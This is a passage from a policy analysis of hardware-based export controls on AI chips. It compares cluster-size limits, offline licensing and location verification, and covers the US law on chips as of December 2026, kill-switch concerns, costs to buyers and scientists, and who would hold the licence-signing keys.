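If the chips had come in sets of 128, the buyer in China would have received about 19 separate clusters instead of one. All 2,400 chips would still have worked and could have served existing models to many users.

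Under offline licensing, the chips would have worked until their licences ran out. Ansari describes a version from the RAND paper in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. But if the smuggler had kept the shell company in good standing and continued to obtain licences, the chips could have trained one model together.

In a location check, a trusted "landmark" server sends a signal to a chip and times the signed reply, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The check would have shown that the chips were no longer near Malaysia, or that they had stopped replying, but it would not have stopped them from working.

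| Mechanism | What it stops | What it leaves possible | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limit | Large clusters | Smuggling, and any work that fits in one set | No product and no requirement |
| Offline licensing | Use without permission | Large clusters of licensed chips | Detailed designs; a US congressman plans a bill |
| Location check | Nothing directly, but it reveals diversion | All uses, until someone intervenes | NVIDIA software in use; a requirement is close to becoming law |

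Location checks work well with an adjustable set, which already depends on renewable licences. The issuer could refuse to renew the licences of chips that fail a check. A smuggler would then lose the use of the fast links as well as the chance to build a larger cluster.

Location checks are furthest ahead partly because they are cheap. CNAS cites an estimate that a version needing only software and landmark servers would cost less than $1 million.

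### The law in December 2026

No US rule now requires a fixed-set or adjustable-set limit. The closest is a November 2026 Commerce Department rule on remote access. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland describes the rule as a first step toward keeping Chinese companies from using overseas clusters that could train advanced models. The restriction is only legal, so the chips in those clusters can still communicate with any others.

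In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing exports of chips like NVIDIA's H200 to China and Macau case by case. A chip qualifies if its processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory, so this limit does not restrict how many chips can work together.

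ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists another condition, which caps the total processing power exported at half of what goes to customers in the United States. The text in the Federal Register also requires buyers to screen remote users and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment. A buyer who met these conditions could connect all its H200s in one cluster. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has since stopped selling H200s to China.

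Congress is about to go further. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as NVIDIA's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

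Early versions of the Chip Security Act would have directed officials to study mechanisms that slow a chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. A House committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that moves away from such limits. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and fixed-set and adjustable-set limits both hinder capability by design. The amendment also does not order physical changes to hardware for location checks. Exporters could satisfy it with regular audits or responses to landmark servers.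 The final rule would be due a year after the law took effect.

This wording does not forbid set limits, and it leaves the Commerce Department's other export powers intact, so the department could still offer an exemption for chips sold in sets. The amendment also calls for officials to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms, which is what CNAS and Burga want. Eastland reports that the three bills changed little in the final negotiations.

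Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to check its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). This is offline licensing rather than an adjustable set, but a chip that can check such a licence has much of what an adjustable set needs.

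### Back doors and kill switches

NVIDIA argued against built-in controls in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the customer's control and would help hackers. He did not object to optional software that customers control. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, but NVIDIA denied that the chip had any.

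Opponents of such controls can cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency promoted it in the 1990s as a security device, but it contained a back door that gave officials access to private data. CNAS accepts that the chip was severely flawed but argues that a good mechanism needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door.

How far this objection applies to a set limit depends on the design. A fixed set needs no remote commands after it leaves the factory, so there is no remote switch for a hacker or hostile government to use. The remaining danger is a fault that makes healthy chips reject one another. An adjustable set accepts outside instructions, so someone who stole the issuer's key could approve larger sets, and someone who blocked renewals could break up a customer's cluster.

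The industry has been more flexible about tracking than its public statements suggested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

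On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips they have and where those chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is weak evidence about set limits, because tracking doesn't make the chips less useful to customers.

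China's objection would matter little for export control if the United States followed Burga and kept these chips away from China anyway, but it would be central to an agreement between the two countries. China would be very unlikely to accept a system in which an American company or agency could stop Chinese data centres by withholding a file, and the United States would object to China having the same power over American ones.

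### Sales, science and privacy

A chipmaker would gain customers if a fixed-set or adjustable-set limit replaced a ban, but would lose some to foreign competitors if the limit applied to chips they can already buy without it. CNAS warns that broad controls already encourage foreign companies to remove American firms from their supply chains.

Buyers would also pay for repairs and lost performance. Burga puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so a set of 128 costs $3.2 million. Under the earlier failure assumptions, a fixed set would need 23 spares to last five years, adding $575,000. If the chips had to encrypt their NVLink traffic without dedicated circuits, they would lose about 3% of their computing power, worth nearly $100,000 per set. Buyers would probably expect a discount for the higher running costs and lower performance.

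Scientists could lose much more, because large simulations exchange data constantly and have no equivalent of low-communication training. For example, a simulation of air or water might divide space into small cubes and spread the region over many sets of 128 H100s. At 100 bytes per cube, each set has memory for about 100 billion cubes. After every time step, each set has to exchange the values on the six faces of its region with neighbouring sets, which is about 5 GB of data at 40 bytes per cube.

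If the arithmetic requires four passes through the chips' memory, a step without a bandwidth limit takes about a tenth of a second. At 1 GB/s, the exchange alone takes five seconds, so the simulation runs about 50 times slower. At 1 Mb/s, each step takes nearly 12 hours. A limit that stops low-communication training would also stop this kind of science, unless the whole simulation fitted in one set.

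Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing. A regulator could instead exempt particular institutions, either by letting a laboratory buy ordinary chips under a conventional export licence or by giving it a digital licence for a larger set of chips. Somebody would then have to make sure that the laboratory doesn't train a large model, which is the problem the limit was meant to solve.

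The effect on privacy is smaller. According to Burga, a location check reveals only a broad area, tens to hundreds of miles across. A fixed set can work without sending information to anyone. An adjustable set reveals more, because the owner has to tell the issuer which chips it wants to connect. Over several years, the issuer would learn when a company expanded, how many chips had failed and how it divided its machines between projects. The issuer would not learn what the chips were calculating, but companies would still want to keep their expansion, failure and allocation records from a competitor or a foreign government.

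### Who would hold the signing key?

If only one government could issue licences for adjustable sets, it could refuse to renew the licences of every company in another country, and their chips would stop working as clusters within days. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disabling political, not technical, and expects many states to find this much leverage unacceptable.

CNAS says that offline licensing does not imply the power to shut chips down remotely at will, and does not recommend that power. But if licences last a week, a customer who loses the issuer's approval has only a few days left on its current licence.

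Several parties could share the power to sign. CNAS suggests requiring agreement from both governments and companies. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues would require approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments.

If five parties share control and a licence needs approval from three of them, each chip could store five public keys (about 160 bytes in total) and accept any licence with at least three valid signatures. Alternatively, the parties could split one private key into five shares. Any three holders could then produce a single ordinary signature together, without anyone holding the whole key. The chip's checking circuits would stay the same, but the signature would not show which three had signed.

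If all five parties must sign a licence, any one of them can cut off a customer by refusing. If only three must sign, cutting off a customer takes three refusals, but three parties can also approve an oversized set against the wishes of the other two. Requiring three signatures also makes delays rarer. If each party independently misses one request in 20, a licence will be late 23% of the time with five required signatures and about 0.1% of the time with three.

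The chips could require a different number of signatures for each kind of request. Renewing a set at its present size might take two of five signatures, and enlarging it might take four. Shutting a customer down would then take four refusals, while any two parties could prevent an expansion. But two sympathetic parties could keep renewing an old limit after better training methods had made it useless.

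Two rival governments would find it harder to share control. If both have to sign, each can cut off the other's chips by refusing, but if one signature is enough, each can approve whatever it likes for itself. Adding a neutral third party and requiring two of the three signatures would break ties, but the third party would then decide every dispute between them.

Whoever signs the firmware can remove the limit, so the parties that share the licence key would also have to approve any update that affects the limit. This could delay urgent security fixes. Ansari rates a related idea, joint cryptographic approval of training runs, as "speculative". The idea has no prototype, and its designers have yet to settle who would sign or what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

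### Chips without the limit

Rules that apply only to new chips leave existing ones unrestricted. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Some of these chips could be in places that nobody monitors. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 5,000 older chips would be 39 times the size of a 128-chip set and could run without a licence. Scher and Thiergart's slow network equipment could restrict old chips whose location is known, but not hidden ones.

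The old chips would matter for years. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years after development for chips with such mechanisms to become widespread enough. If chipmakers began in January 2027 and development took the 18 months to four years that CNAS expects, this would happen between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne's figures give a range from late 2030 to late 2034. Export controls could benefit sooner, because a restricted chip limits its buyer from the day it arrives if the buyer can't get enough unrestricted ones.

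A set limit would also need the cooperation of nearly every important chipmaker, which is easier to get now than it may be later. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Ansari warns that the time left in which this concentration makes hardware controls practical is shrinking, and may be no longer than the time needed to develop them.

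A customer who disliked an American limit might buy Huawei's CloudMatrix384 instead. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department respond to this problem for location checks. The department could waive the requirement if foreign chips without location checks became plentiful enough to make it an undue burden on US companies, and if other export powers had not solved the problem. A fixed-set or adjustable-set limit reduces what the customer can do with the chip, so it would probably lead to a waiver request sooner than a location check would.
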